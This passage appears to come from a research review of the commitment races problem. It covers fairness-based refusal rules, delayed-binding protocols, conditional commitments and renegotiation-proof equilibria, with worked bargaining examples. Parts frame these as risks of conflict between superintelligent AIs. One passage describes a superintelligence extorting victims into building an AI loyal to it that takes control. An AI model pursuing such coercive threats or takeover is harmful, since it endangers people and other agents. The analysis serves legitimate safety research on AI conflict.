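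Parfit's slave escapes partly because his master, as Parfit notes, "foolishly" failed to threaten in advance that he would ignore any change in the slave's dispositions. If he had, becoming a threat-ignorer might have been fatal for the slave.

Yudkowsky denies that superintelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He expects sufficiently capable agents to use policies that give neither their opponents nor themselves a reason to try this. He would refuse all offers below $9 from an opponent who did try it.

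Soto agreed that a superintelligence could adopt such a policy, but asked why most would. The idea that nobody should gain from being more sophisticated is a standard of fairness, and agents with different early beliefs may not share it. An AI that thinks most others will predict its behaviour and adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn. Refusing a stubborn opponent also hurts the agent that refuses.

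In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto rejects a broader argument, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that superintelligences will surely be clever enough to coordinate. He accepts that they will probably solve many problems that seem impossible to people, but doubts that this guarantees coordination. Because an updateless agent acts on its early beliefs, it may remain stuck with mistaken beliefs and coordinate poorly with agents that started from different ones.

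### What the other agent must be like

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, identifies two assumptions that could make the rule a complete solution. One is that virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the rule and agree on what is fair. The other is that the opponent chooses its policy in response to the rule. He finds neither plausible. An agent that follows the rule deliberately avoids adapting to unfair demands, so it cannot be confident that its opponent will adapt to the rule.

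The earlier 100-unit example shows why these assumptions matter. Some agents stay flexible, some make a hard demand for 60, and others follow Yudkowsky's rule, asking for half and accepting a demand for 60 with a probability just under 5/6. The first agent's expected share is:

| First agent's policy | Other stays flexible | Other follows the rule | Other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flexible | 50 | 50 | 40 |
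| Follows the rule | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Demands 60 | 60 | just under 50 | 0 |

If everyone follows the rule and expects others to do so, nobody gains by demanding 60, even if the agents cannot see each other's policies. The rule improves on staying flexible because an agent that expects a flexible opponent always gains from a hard demand.

However, the earlier mixed equilibrium, in which each agent demands 60 a fifth of the time and expects 48 units, still exists. An agent that switches to the rule without being noticed expects only 46.7, because it gives up units by refusing demands without deterring anyone.

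Hard demands can succeed even in a population that mostly follows the rule. If rule-followers accept a demand for 60 units 83% of the time, the demander expects 49.8 units from them and 60 from flexible agents, who always accept. Demanding 60 therefore yields more on average than an even split of 50 once flexible agents make up more than about 2% of the population. While nobody makes hard demands, flexible agents do as well as rule-followers, so they have no payoff disadvantage that would keep their numbers down.

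A larger penalty would provide more protection. Yudkowsky argued, in discussing his 2013 proposal, that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents do not make unfairness profitable. People seem to punish low offers more severely than his rule requires. *Ultimatum Game* reports one set of experimental results in which responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers. A proposer could therefore expect $4.80 from an equal split, $4.74 from offering $4, and $3.15 from offering $3. But the responder loses more from harsher refusals whenever an opponent is already committed.

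An agent can still have good reason to follow the rule when neither of DiGiovanni's assumptions fully holds. Suppose all its opponents would demand $6 from someone who always gives in, but some would demand only $5 from a known rule-follower. The rule gains the agent $1 against opponents who lower their demand and costs it about $0.67 on average against the rest, so it pays if more than 40% lower their demand. If the higher demand is $9, the threshold falls to 10%. These thresholds are modest, but the agent would still refuse one in six of the $6 demands it faced, or four in nine of the $9 demands.

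Yudkowsky's argument depends mainly on opponents knowing or correctly expecting the refusal policy before they commit, and adjusting their demands accordingly. A commitment race makes this doubtful, because each agent has a reason to commit before it learns how the other will respond. DiGiovanni adds that selection should favour policies that influence others who see them, which gives little support to an unseen commitment to fairness.

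In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo argued that an agent that never gives in to threats could still suffer greatly but cannot be exploited, because the threatener gains nothing. DiGiovanni accepted this but disputed Yudkowsky's charge of stupidity. Carrying out a threat against someone who refuses may help nobody, but committing to it could have been a reasonable gamble when the threatener did so.

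DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm. They are riskier than fair demands because fewer kinds of agents will accept them, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical standards of fairness. But he doubts that these pressures are strong enough to rule out conflict among AIs whose values may be very different from people's.

### Whether a general solution exists

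Kokotajlo accepted most of Yudkowsky's argument. He had limited his original claim to consequentialists in the narrow sense, and he agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these cases safely. He was concerned about the AIs that people will actually build. Experts asked to define rationality today are likely to suggest causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or best responses to an opponent, all of which Kokotajlo considers consequentialist in this sense. Developers might build such a theory into an AI, or the AI might absorb it early in its development. The theory could work well in most situations, and the AI might not consider replacing it until it was already in a commitment race.

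Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought this understated the problem. He had worked on it on and off since 2009 and said he and others had got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general theory, even an informal one. He thought it equally plausible that every agent would try to win commitment races as cleverly as it could, perhaps while also trading and cooperating.

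Yudkowsky then agreed that there was "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He said he had been describing properties a solution should have and ruling out naive proposals, and had not claimed to have derived a solution. This position is much weaker than his opening remark suggests. The $6 example shows that an agent has options besides surrender and certain conflict, but it does not show that all capable agents would find compatible policies.

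Kokotajlo remained fairly optimistic. He suggested that an agent could learn to recognise and refuse exploitation, using a standard it could revise as its understanding improved. Real agents may also start with defences acquired through evolution, culture or training. The more common such defences are, the less an agent gains from making an aggressive commitment. He noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it.

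Dai was less reassured by the human record. People often give in to threats, governments negotiate with terrorists, and AIs that learn from people or defer to them may inherit these weaknesses. He also thought exploitation could become much worse, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent rebellion, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take control. Kokotajlo's comparison with kidnapping depends on a government that can punish the kidnapper, and two AIs that meet as equals may have no such authority over them.

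## Waiting, and committing with exceptions

Yudkowsky's rule deters unfair demands only if opponents take it into account before they commit. Other proposals deal with timing more directly. An agent could wait to commit until it knows more, or commit early but allow exceptions.

### What waiting is worth

An agent that makes a commitment gives up options it may later want. One commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* thought Kokotajlo had overlooked this drawback. People are reluctant to swear an oath even though they can break it with some damage to their reputation. The commenter argued that an agent able to enforce its own limits should hesitate far more.

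The 100-unit example gives a sense of what waiting is worth. Suppose A can demand 60 units now, without knowing whether B has already done the same, or wait until it can check. If A waits and finds that B has committed, it accepts 40. If B has not committed, A makes its demand and gets 60. Let *p* be the chance that B has already committed, and *r* the chance that B will have done so by the time A can check. A's expected shares are:

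- committing now: 60(1 − *p*)
- waiting: 60(1 − *r*) + 40*r* = 60 − 20*r*

If B is no more likely to commit while A waits, waiting is better. With *p* and *r* both at 10%, waiting brings A 58 units and committing now brings 54. But B may use the time to commit first, and committing now becomes better once *r* is more than three times *p*. If *r* rises to 40% while *p* stays at 10%, waiting brings only 52. Delay is riskier when the hard demand is larger: if A would demand 80 units, committing now is better once *r* is more than a third higher than *p*.

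Kokotajlo replied that he had already accounted for the options an agent loses by committing. He called the race a collective action problem, in which coordination would let everyone commit later. In the example, A can safely wait only if B is also likely to wait. An institution that slowed both agents down could therefore help, provided it also dealt with simultaneous demands.

### A delay before commitments bind

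The "boomerang" protocol is a proposal for such an institution. Agents make their commitments through a shared system that records when they published them. The name comes from Chicken: a driver throws out the steering wheel, but it flies back once and gives the driver a last chance to catch it. The basic procedure is:

1. An agent publishes a commitment, which becomes binding after a fixed delay that nobody can shorten.
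2. Before the delay ends, the agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw the commitment. It submits a scrambled version of this decision, which it cannot change later, and reveals the original after the delay.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, driving on while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving alone is worth −20. The delay is one minute. Alice publishes a commitment to drive on. Bob has not yet seen it, so he does the same a second later. Bob can now submit the decision "withdraw if Alice confirms". Alice cannot make her decision depend on Bob's, because her commitment becomes binding first. She confirms, Bob withdraws, and they avoid the crash.

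Bob never does worse with this conditional decision than by insisting on driving on. If Alice confirms, he gets −20 instead of −100, and if she withdraws, he gets 10 either way. Alice can therefore expect him to yield. With these payoffs, she should confirm unless she thinks the chance that Bob will insist regardless is more than about 27%.

A fourth rule lets the drivers improve on this result. Bob could offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly admit that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1 unit. He would allow Alice's decision to depend on whether he keeps this promise, even though his new commitment becomes binding after hers. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob −1 instead of −20. She can refuse and hold out for a better offer, which creates a small bargaining problem, so the protocol may need a deadline for offers to let both drivers know which offer is final.

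Many of the details are meant to prevent new races. If agents could shorten the delay, each would hurry to do so. If Alice could prove early that she would confirm, she would have a reason to do so before Bob. The rules therefore let anyone who learns her decision in advance cancel her commitment, which gives her a reason to keep it secret. Even submitting the scrambled decision very quickly would suggest that she had not changed her mind, so agents may have to wait before submitting it.

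The drivers still race to publish first, and both may still choose their demands with almost no thought. Alice gets the better result only because she was a second faster. The drivers could also get around the rules. Alice could announce her decision and pay a trusted intermediary to scramble and submit it, so that others believed her but lacked the information needed to cancel her commitment. Bob might insist on driving on to build a reputation for ruthlessness, hoping that future opponents would yield even when they had published first.

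The protocol also works only if everyone who could make a credible commitment elsewhere takes part. Suppose Bob publishes second, then visibly binds himself outside the system while Alice can still withdraw. Alice's best response is to withdraw, so Bob wins. If outside commitments are easy, both drivers will want to make them and the original race returns. One critic objected that the fastest agent would also prefer an irrevocable commitment from the start. A defender replied that this agent loses nothing by using the protocol, because its commitment becomes binding first. That reply fails if slower agents can commit elsewhere during the delay.

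The shared system could be a powerful international body or a blockchain network such as Ethereum, but it would have to require fewer resources or be more credible than the alternatives. Its members could penalise outside commitments, though each would prefer to leave this to others. They might agree to the rules more readily before they knew who would be fastest.

A fixed delay also helps only if the agents discover the clash before the delay ends. Kokotajlo's two AIs meet many years after they commit, so even a one-year delay would have ended long before they met.

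### Refusing to look

An agent might avoid the pressure to commit by refusing to learn what others have done. This requires no shared system. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. The commenter suggested adding a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, so that the drivers could still react to each other's movements.

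Kokotajlo answered that a blindfold is much like a commitment. The wearer cannot see the opponent, but the opponent can see the blindfold and conclude that the wearer will act on prior expectations. A driver may put one on for this reason. Kokotajlo also thought that a driver with only a blindfold would beat one who had both a blindfold and a scanner. The commenter replied that giving up the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it. Two drivers who each wrongly expect the other to be more cautious could still crash.

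Kokotajlo later suggested a more limited use of deliberate ignorance. An AI could keep studying cooperation in general while avoiding detailed thought about what its adversaries might commit to. It would choose a bargaining strategy only after finding one with good properties. This could reduce hasty commitments, but it depends on the AI recognising dangerous lines of thought before following them too far.

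In April 2025 another participant in the debate made the stronger claim that superintelligences would face no urgent time pressure at all. The argument assumes that agents learn about each other's commitments only by simulating each other. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates the others and before its own reasoning becomes too long for them to simulate. Agents that commit hastily would either be too simple to have any power or be the creations of more intelligent agents, which could have chosen more carefully.

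The agents must still choose their demands without seeing each other's, so the argument includes a way to limit the damage if the demands are incompatible. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each commits to destroy anything the other takes above 49%. Each also commits to destroy a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% its own share falls below 51%.

Each side starts with 50% and loses 1% to the other's first penalty, which leaves 49%. That is 2% short of its demand, so each destroys another 1% of the other's share, leaving 48%. Both are now 3% short, which raises the total extra penalty to 1.5% and leaves 47.5%. The steps keep shrinking until each side has 47%. The demands exceeded the pie by 2%, and the penalties destroyed 6% of it.

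The extra penalty discourages gambling on a high demand. Without it, a side could demand 70%, hoping the other would ask for only 30%. If the other demanded 51% instead, the gambler would still get 49%, the same as it would have got with a modest demand. When both sides apply the extra penalty, the gambler gets 28% and the other side gets 9%.

The damage grows quickly as demands rise. If both sides demand the same share *D*, which is at least 50%, and apply these penalties, each is left with 200 − 3*D* percent:

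| Each side's demand | Each side's final share | Pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

Two demands for 60% are therefore less disastrous than in the original example, where both agents got nothing, but they still waste most of the pie. The scheme's proposer expected superintelligences to make closely matching demands because they would understand each other's biases. The scheme does not explain how agents with different ideas of fairness would come to make such demands.

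Its author soon worried that an agent might accidentally imagine its counterpart accurately enough to be influenced by it, and put the chance that the solution would work at 75%. Three days later, the author conceded a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that has committed to resist ultimatums could do better by adding an exception for counterparts that bound themselves to an ultimatum before learning about the exception. This would avoid a ruinous fight without encouraging those counterparts, since they did not know about it. But if other agents reason in the same way, those that bind themselves to ultimatums before learning about such exceptions will win, and the race may return. The author then claimed only that the penalties can keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

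### Choosing the exceptions

Exceptions let an agent commit now and still benefit from what it learns later. Each of Kokotajlo's AIs could promise to punish bullying unless it discovers that its counterpart was following another reasonable standard of fairness. But a commenter who proposed something similar then noticed that a counterpart could withdraw its offer unless the agent answered almost immediately, before working out whether the exception applied.

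Another suggestion was to commit to a procedure instead of a demand. When two agents met, they would agree on a description of their situation and then apply a bargaining solution such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. Agents who made this commitment could keep learning about the world without revising it. But they would still need to accept the same bargaining solution, and Kokotajlo's AIs disagreed about which one to use. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be reasonable but was wary of it, because other commitments that had once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

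How exploitable an exception is depends largely on who controls the event that triggers it. If A demands 60 units unless the resource proves smaller than expected, B gains little influence over A, as long as B can't fake the evidence. But if the exception applies whenever B refuses, B can trigger it at will. To tell safe exceptions from exploitable ones, A has to think about how B might respond, which it may be afraid to do in a commitment race. Soto makes a similar point about agents that choose in advance which information they will act on. They have to choose before they have thought much, so they may choose badly, and they also face pressure to make this choice early.

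The 100-unit example bears out DiGiovanni's warning that revocable demands invite higher ones. Let a revocable demand be a demand for 60 units that an agent withdraws if it meets an incompatible one, and suppose that two revocable demands cancel out and lead to an equal split. The first agent's share is then:

| First agent's choice | Other makes a revocable demand | Other makes a hard demand |
|---|---|---|
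| Revocable demand for 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Hard demand for 60 | 60 | 0 |

Against every opponent, an individual agent does at least as well with the revocable demand as it does by staying flexible, and it gets 60 units instead of 50 from a flexible one. But the payoffs in the table are the same as in the original game, with the revocable demand replacing flexibility, so the temptation to make a hard demand and the risk of a clash are unchanged. A hard bargainer also has no reason to stop at 60, because an agent that always backs down will accept 20 when its counterpart demands 80.

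A narrower exception would work better. A could withdraw its demand only if B's demand is revocable on the same terms. Two agents with this policy get 50 units each. Neither gains by switching, since a hard demand would bring nothing and flexibility would bring 40. However, the agents must be able to read each other's terms and recognise them as equivalent. If B locks in a hard demand before learning about A's policy, the two still clash.

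An updateless agent doesn't have to specify its exceptions in advance. When a situation arises, it can work out which conditional commitment would have looked best beforehand and act as if it had made it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers a game of Chicken in which one driver perfectly predicts the other, Alice, and moves first. The predictor drives on if Alice would respond by swerving, but swerves if her policy is to drive on anyway. An "open-minded" agent also allows for possibilities it had not thought of, by asking what it would have chosen if it had known about them from the start. DiGiovanni treats deciding to reason this way as a commitment, so an agent that does it is still in the race.

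### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, worked out how much two players can achieve when each can make its commitment depend on the other's. Such commitments can contradict each other, as when two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50 and no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the action it produces. Each shop's advertisement must then specify a price for every advertisement its competitor could publish.

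One of their examples applies the conditional promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma to a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. If the lawyers know each other's types, a spouse never does worse by hiring a flexible one.

The theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of actions. For each such game, there is a set of conditional commitments that can make any outcome an equilibrium, including one that involves a lottery, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The players remain free not to commit.

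To prove this, Kalai and colleagues have each player submit a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum selects an outcome from the plan. For example, a plan might give A 60 units if the fraction is below 0.5 and give B 60 otherwise. If A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3, so the fraction is 0.3 and A gets the larger share. Neither player can change the odds as long as the other picks its number at random. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback actions, which each chooses to keep the other's payoff low.

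In the 100-unit example, an agent can always secure 40 by giving way. Conditional commitments can therefore make every split from 60–40 to 40–60 stable. They can also stabilise wasteful arrangements, such as a plan in which both agents stay flexible 82% of the time and clash the other 18%. Each agent expects 41 units under this plan, and neither gains by rejecting it, because the other would then demand 60 and leave at most 40.

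The agents still have to choose the same equilibrium from among many. Suppose A submits a plan for a 60–40 split and B submits one for 40–60. Either plan would be stable and efficient if both agents adopted it. Because the plans differ, both agents fall back on demanding 60 and get nothing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination". They compare the problem to a buyer and a seller choosing from the contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to choose the same contract without communicating but fairly likely to if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. Agents that can talk before committing may therefore have a good chance of coordinating, but in a commitment race each may prefer to make its favourite commitment before they talk.

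A lottery can make it easier to settle on a contract when both sides want something they cannot divide. Kalai and colleagues describe two parents disputing custody of a child. The parent who gets custody receives a payoff of 3 and the other receives 2, but both receive nothing if they both insist or both yield. Under their contract, each parent puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One parent gets custody if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they differ. If either parent chooses at random, both have an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other does. But both parents must first agree to use this contract.

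*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* later extended the theorem to players with private information. Players can make disclosure depend on what the others commit to and whether they also disclose. This allows efficient outcomes and addresses one of the causes of conflict that DiGiovanni identified, but the players still have to choose between many equilibria.

In *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome. Efficiency alone would not settle how to divide the 100 units. Kalai and colleagues also ask whether an outside body would supply the means of commitment or the players would create their own. If the agents have to agree on a protocol themselves, each may favour rules that lead to its preferred division, and either may commit by other means before they agree.

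## Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated games and in bargaining

Agents that fail to avoid a clash might still renegotiate. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this possibility mainly in repeated games, where the same players meet repeatedly. Players who can always renegotiate should not stay in a situation that is bad for both of them. But for the same reason, they can no longer deter each other by threatening to create such a situation.

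### Why a mutually harmful threat looks empty

Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, give a simple example. Two players play a game twice, each choosing A, B or C each time. Each gets 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 1 if both choose C. A player who chooses B against A gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Any other mismatch gives both nothing.

Both would like to choose A, but each would then be tempted to switch to B. They can prevent this by agreeing to choose A in the first round and B in the second, with the threat that both will choose C in the second if either cheats. An honest player gets 4 + 3 = 7 in total, and a cheat gets 5 + 1 = 6. The threat is credible in the usual sense, because a player who expects the other to choose C can do no better than C.

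Suppose the players can talk again before the second round. If one has cheated, both would rather get 3 from B than 1 from C, so they have reason to overlook the cheating. A player who foresees this expects 5 + 3 = 8 from cheating. Cooperation in the first round then breaks down, and the players choose B twice and get 6 each, which is 1 less than they would each get if they couldn't renegotiate the punishment.

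Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study the same difficulty in games that continue indefinitely. They argue that it is inconsistent to expect players to negotiate a good agreement at the start but accept a bad outcome later, when they could negotiate again.

### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin begin with subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, whatever has happened so far. Each equilibrium prescribes a plan for the rest of the game, called a "continuation", after every possible history. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations gives both players more than another does. If one did, players facing the worse continuation could agree to switch to the better one, as if the history had been different.

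Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently developed the same concept under the name internal consistency. An equilibrium's continuations are compared only with each other, so very poor outcomes can pass the test. For example, defecting in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma passes because that equilibrium has only one continuation, which leaves the players no better one to switch to.

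Farrell and Maskin therefore add a stronger test. They call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another equilibrium that passes the weak test. Some games have no such equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray's stronger concept always has a solution, but it allows players to stay with a plan that is worse for both than some alternative if that alternative is open to a similar objection.

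These definitions assume that an old plan no longer applies once both players prefer a new one. Farrell and Maskin describe a rival approach by Peter DeMarzo, in which any player can insist on returning to the original plan at any time. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. How much renegotiation undermines threats therefore depends on who can reopen an agreement and what happens if someone refuses. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation a "longstanding challenge".

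### Punishments that benefit the victim

Some threats survive renegotiation because the player who carries them out has no wish to stop. Farrell and Maskin turn this idea into a condition. Take a pair of average payoffs, *v*₁ and *v*₂, that the players could achieve and that gives each more than the other could hold it to. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium with these payoffs is weakly renegotiation-proof when each player *i* can be punished by a pair of actions with two properties:

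- player *i* gets less than *v*ᵢ, even if it responds to the punishment in the way that is best for itself in that round
- the other player, *j*, gets at least *v*ⱼ while punishing

The condition is also necessary once "less than" is relaxed to "no more than". Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof that the strict version is sufficient, and repaired it by making the condition slightly more demanding. The second property contains the main idea, that a punisher must do at least as well while punishing as it would have done if nobody had cheated (*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, 2025).

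In Farrell and Maskin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets −1. The best-known way to sustain cooperation is to threaten that both players will defect forever once either one defects. This fails the weak test for renegotiation-proofness, because the players get 0 each during the punishment but would get 2 each by restarting the same equilibrium.

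A different punishment survives renegotiation. After an offence, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The offender gets −1 in that round and would like to skip it, but the victim gets 3 instead of 2, so it has no reason to agree.

The offender also has to accept the punishment, and whether it will depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. A player that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, so it is worse off if 3*δ* is greater than 1. An offender that refuses the punishment also gains 1 immediately, since it gets 0 instead of −1, but the punishment then restarts in the next round and it loses 3. So neither cheating nor refusing the punishment benefits a player when *δ* is above 1/3.

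Permanent mutual defection requires just as much patience to deter cheating, so renegotiation doesn't weaken cooperation here. Farrell and Maskin point out that this is unusual. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the victim can hold the offender to its minimum payoff while getting more than the victim would under mutual cooperation, and many games offer no such punishment.

When two firms compete on price, for example, a firm can hardly punish its rival without sacrificing its own profit. Farrell and Maskin calculate that an efficient price-fixing agreement then survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the joint profit. If the firms choose quantities instead, the minimum falls to one-ninth. Renegotiation can therefore give the weaker side some protection, since a firm with a very small share would cheat and its rival could not credibly punish it. Evans and Maskin (1989),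 in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that almost every two-player game has at least one efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test if the players are patient enough.

### Why a 60–40 settlement survives

These ideas separate the two ways bargaining lock-in can go wrong when two agents divide 100 units. If both have locked in a demand for 60 but can still renegotiate, they should not stay in the clash. If only one has locked in that demand, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. All 100 units are in use, so any change that helps the second agent hurts the first, and the first will refuse it.

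Renegotiation therefore does not change the 10-unit reward for committing first. The settlement may be unfair, but the agents will not renegotiate it for that reason alone, because the side that benefits from it would have to agree.

Repetition changes this only if the agents can choose again in every round. Suppose they divide a new 100 units each time, and each decides afresh whether to make a hard demand for 60 or stay flexible. Four possible arrangements fare as follows:

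| Arrangement | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 in every round and B gives way | Passes | Passes |
| Equal splits; an agent that demands 60 must accept 40 in the next two rounds | Passes | Passes |
| Each agent demands 60 with probability 1/5 in every round | Passes | Fails |
| Equal splits; a demand for 60 leads to several rounds of mutual conflict | Fails | Fails |

The one-sided arrangement passes both tests because it is stable and wastes nothing. The equal split can also pass, since its punishment works like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The victim gets 60 instead of 50 for two rounds, so it has no wish to stop early. The punishment deters a hard demand if a payoff in the next round is worth more than about 62% of the same payoff now, because the offender gains 10 units in one round and then loses 10 in each of the next two.

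The random arrangement is the mixed equilibrium described earlier, in which each agent expects 48 units. It passes the weak test only because its continuations are all identical. It fails the strong test if the agents are patient enough to sustain equal splits, which both would prefer.

In the last arrangement, an agent tries to deter hard demands by threatening to fight. Fighting hurts both sides, so renegotiation removes the threat. This can help an aggressive agent, because its victim loses a means of deterrence while the aggressor keeps its gains.

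The two-round punishment does not work against an agent that has bound itself permanently, because the offender must accept 40 units afterwards and an agent locked into demanding 60 cannot. Its opponent can only give way or fight, and will prefer to give way if it has a chance to reconsider before fighting.

### Dutta's model of costly concessions

Two agents dividing a single resource may also be able to keep bargaining after their first demands clash. Dutta studied this case in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024. It extends his earlier one-round model, described above, to as many rounds as the players need. In the simplest version, two players divide a pie worth 1:

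1. Both announce demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the pie, each player gets what it asked for.
2. If they do not fit, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has left. Accepting costs a player *k* for every unit that it concedes.
3. If both stick, they begin again in the next round, when any agreement is worth less to them because of the delay.

As in the one-round model, a large demand strengthens the other side's commitment. Suppose A demands the whole pie, which leaves B with no reason to back down. If *k* is 1 for both players and each round of delay reduces payoffs by 10%, B can demand 0.04. If A concedes, it gets 0.96 minus a 0.04 penalty for backing down, or 0.92. Waiting could bring it at most 0.90, so A gives up its demand for the whole pie.

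In equilibrium, no player makes a costly concession, because a player who expected to back down would do better to demand the smaller amount from the start and avoid the cost. In each round, the players therefore either make demands that add up to exactly the amount available or make incompatible demands and both stick to them. Dutta focuses on equilibria in which players do not randomize their demands.

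These equilibria can include delay even when the players know each other's payoffs. If both expect the other to demand too much now and to settle later, neither gains by being reasonable early. The delay is limited because a long wait makes conceding more attractive. With *k* = 1, a 10% loss per round and an equal split at the end, the players can waste up to three rounds and lose about 27% of the pie. With *k* = 10, they can waste up to 17 rounds and lose about 83%.

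Dutta shows that demands must start high and fall as agreement approaches, at least when players' strategies do not depend on which offers they have rejected. In the three-round example, each player must demand at least 0.91 in the first round, 0.79 in the second and 0.65 in the third, before both ask for half. If one player demanded less, the other could also demand somewhat less and force the first player to concede.

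Adding renegotiation-proofness eliminates the delay. The game looks the same after every failed round, so players who would agree after three failures could have made the same agreement at the start. Dutta attributes this insight to "familiar" bargainers, who know each other well enough to abandon an equilibrium that is worse for both.

Players who agree immediately may still divide the pie unequally. If they are equally patient and both have *k* = 1, any division that gives each player between one-third and two-thirds of the pie survives. The range narrows as the penalty for conceding rises, and at *k* = 10 each player gets between about 48% and 52%. A 60–40 split survives only if *k* is at most 2.

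When the players' costs of conceding differ, high costs can make a one-sided result the only one that survives. Suppose both players' costs are very high, but A's is twice B's. If they are equally patient, A gets two-thirds of the pie. If their costs are equally high but A loses value from delay twice as fast as B, A gets one-third. Dutta proves that in the limit of high costs, the result is the Kalai, or proportional, bargaining solution, which gives the players gains in a fixed ratio. Here, that ratio depends on their relative patience and costs of conceding. This solution is different from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in Kokotajlo's example.

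As in Muthoo's model, commitment power then affects the division without wasting any of the pie. Dutta takes the costs of conceding as given. If agents could choose those costs before they met, each would want to make its own higher than the other's, and the competition to commit would return at that earlier stage.

### Agents that meet for the first time

Dutta acknowledges that renegotiation-proofness may not suit "strangers or relatively inexperienced bargainers". He suggests that delay may arise when people follow a norm that generally works well but works badly in their case. Bargainers who know each other can ignore the norm because each trusts the other to do the same.

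Greater intelligence might replace part of this familiarity. Two capable agents who have never met could each work out that delay is wasteful, but they would still have to expect the same division. With *k* = 1 and a 10% loss per round, both 60–40 and 50–50 are renegotiation-proof. If A expects the first and demands 60 of 100 units, while B expects the second and demands 50, their demands exceed the total by 10.

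Conceding would give A 50 minus a cost of 10, or 40. Getting its 60 after waiting a round would be worth 54 to it now. B would have 30 after conceding and expects 45 from waiting. Both stick to their demands and lose a tenth of the value, although each agent's strategy would have been efficient if the other had shared its expectations. They may learn from the failure and settle in the next round, but agents can't do this if their first clash destroys what they are fighting over.

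In one result that does not mention familiarity, Dutta shows that if strategies depend neither on past rounds nor on how many rounds have passed, the possible outcomes are exactly the renegotiation-proof ones. Strangers using such strategies would therefore avoid delay, but only in equilibrium, where each already predicts the other's demand correctly.

Farrell and Maskin likewise assume that players can negotiate before the game and after each round, and that they easily reach any credible agreement that benefits both. Even in Pei's repeated model, where lasting precedents can support equal demands, players renegotiate at the beginning of each period, before they commit. In a commitment race, players can commit before any negotiation starts.

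Talking first does not always produce a stable plan either. In *Renegotiation-Safe Protocols*, Pass and shelat (2011) let a player propose new strategies for everyone when its turn comes to move. The proposal must benefit the proposer and must not be open to a further successful proposal later. A strategy is "renegotiation-safe" if no player can expect to gain from such a proposal. In Farrell and Maskin's concept, by contrast, both players must prefer the new plan.

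Pass and shelat prove that some finite games have no renegotiation-safe strategies. In their example, two players make simultaneous announcements and then play a game with no equilibrium that both like best. The 100-unit game also has no such equilibrium. Its equilibria are the 60–40 split, the 40–60 split and the random arrangement worth 48 to each agent, so under any plan at least one agent expects less than 60. That agent can use its announcement to propose its favourite equilibrium. Nobody could overturn the proposal later, because only the final choices remain and neither agent gains by departing from an equilibrium alone. Every plan can therefore be challenged successfully.

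Safe strategies always exist if everyone sees each move and only one player moves in each round, except possibly the last. But if the two agents speak in turn before dividing the 100 units, the last to speak gets 60, since it can replace any other plan with its favourite. A fixed order prevents instability by giving one side the advantage. Agents in a commitment race would still have to agree on the order.

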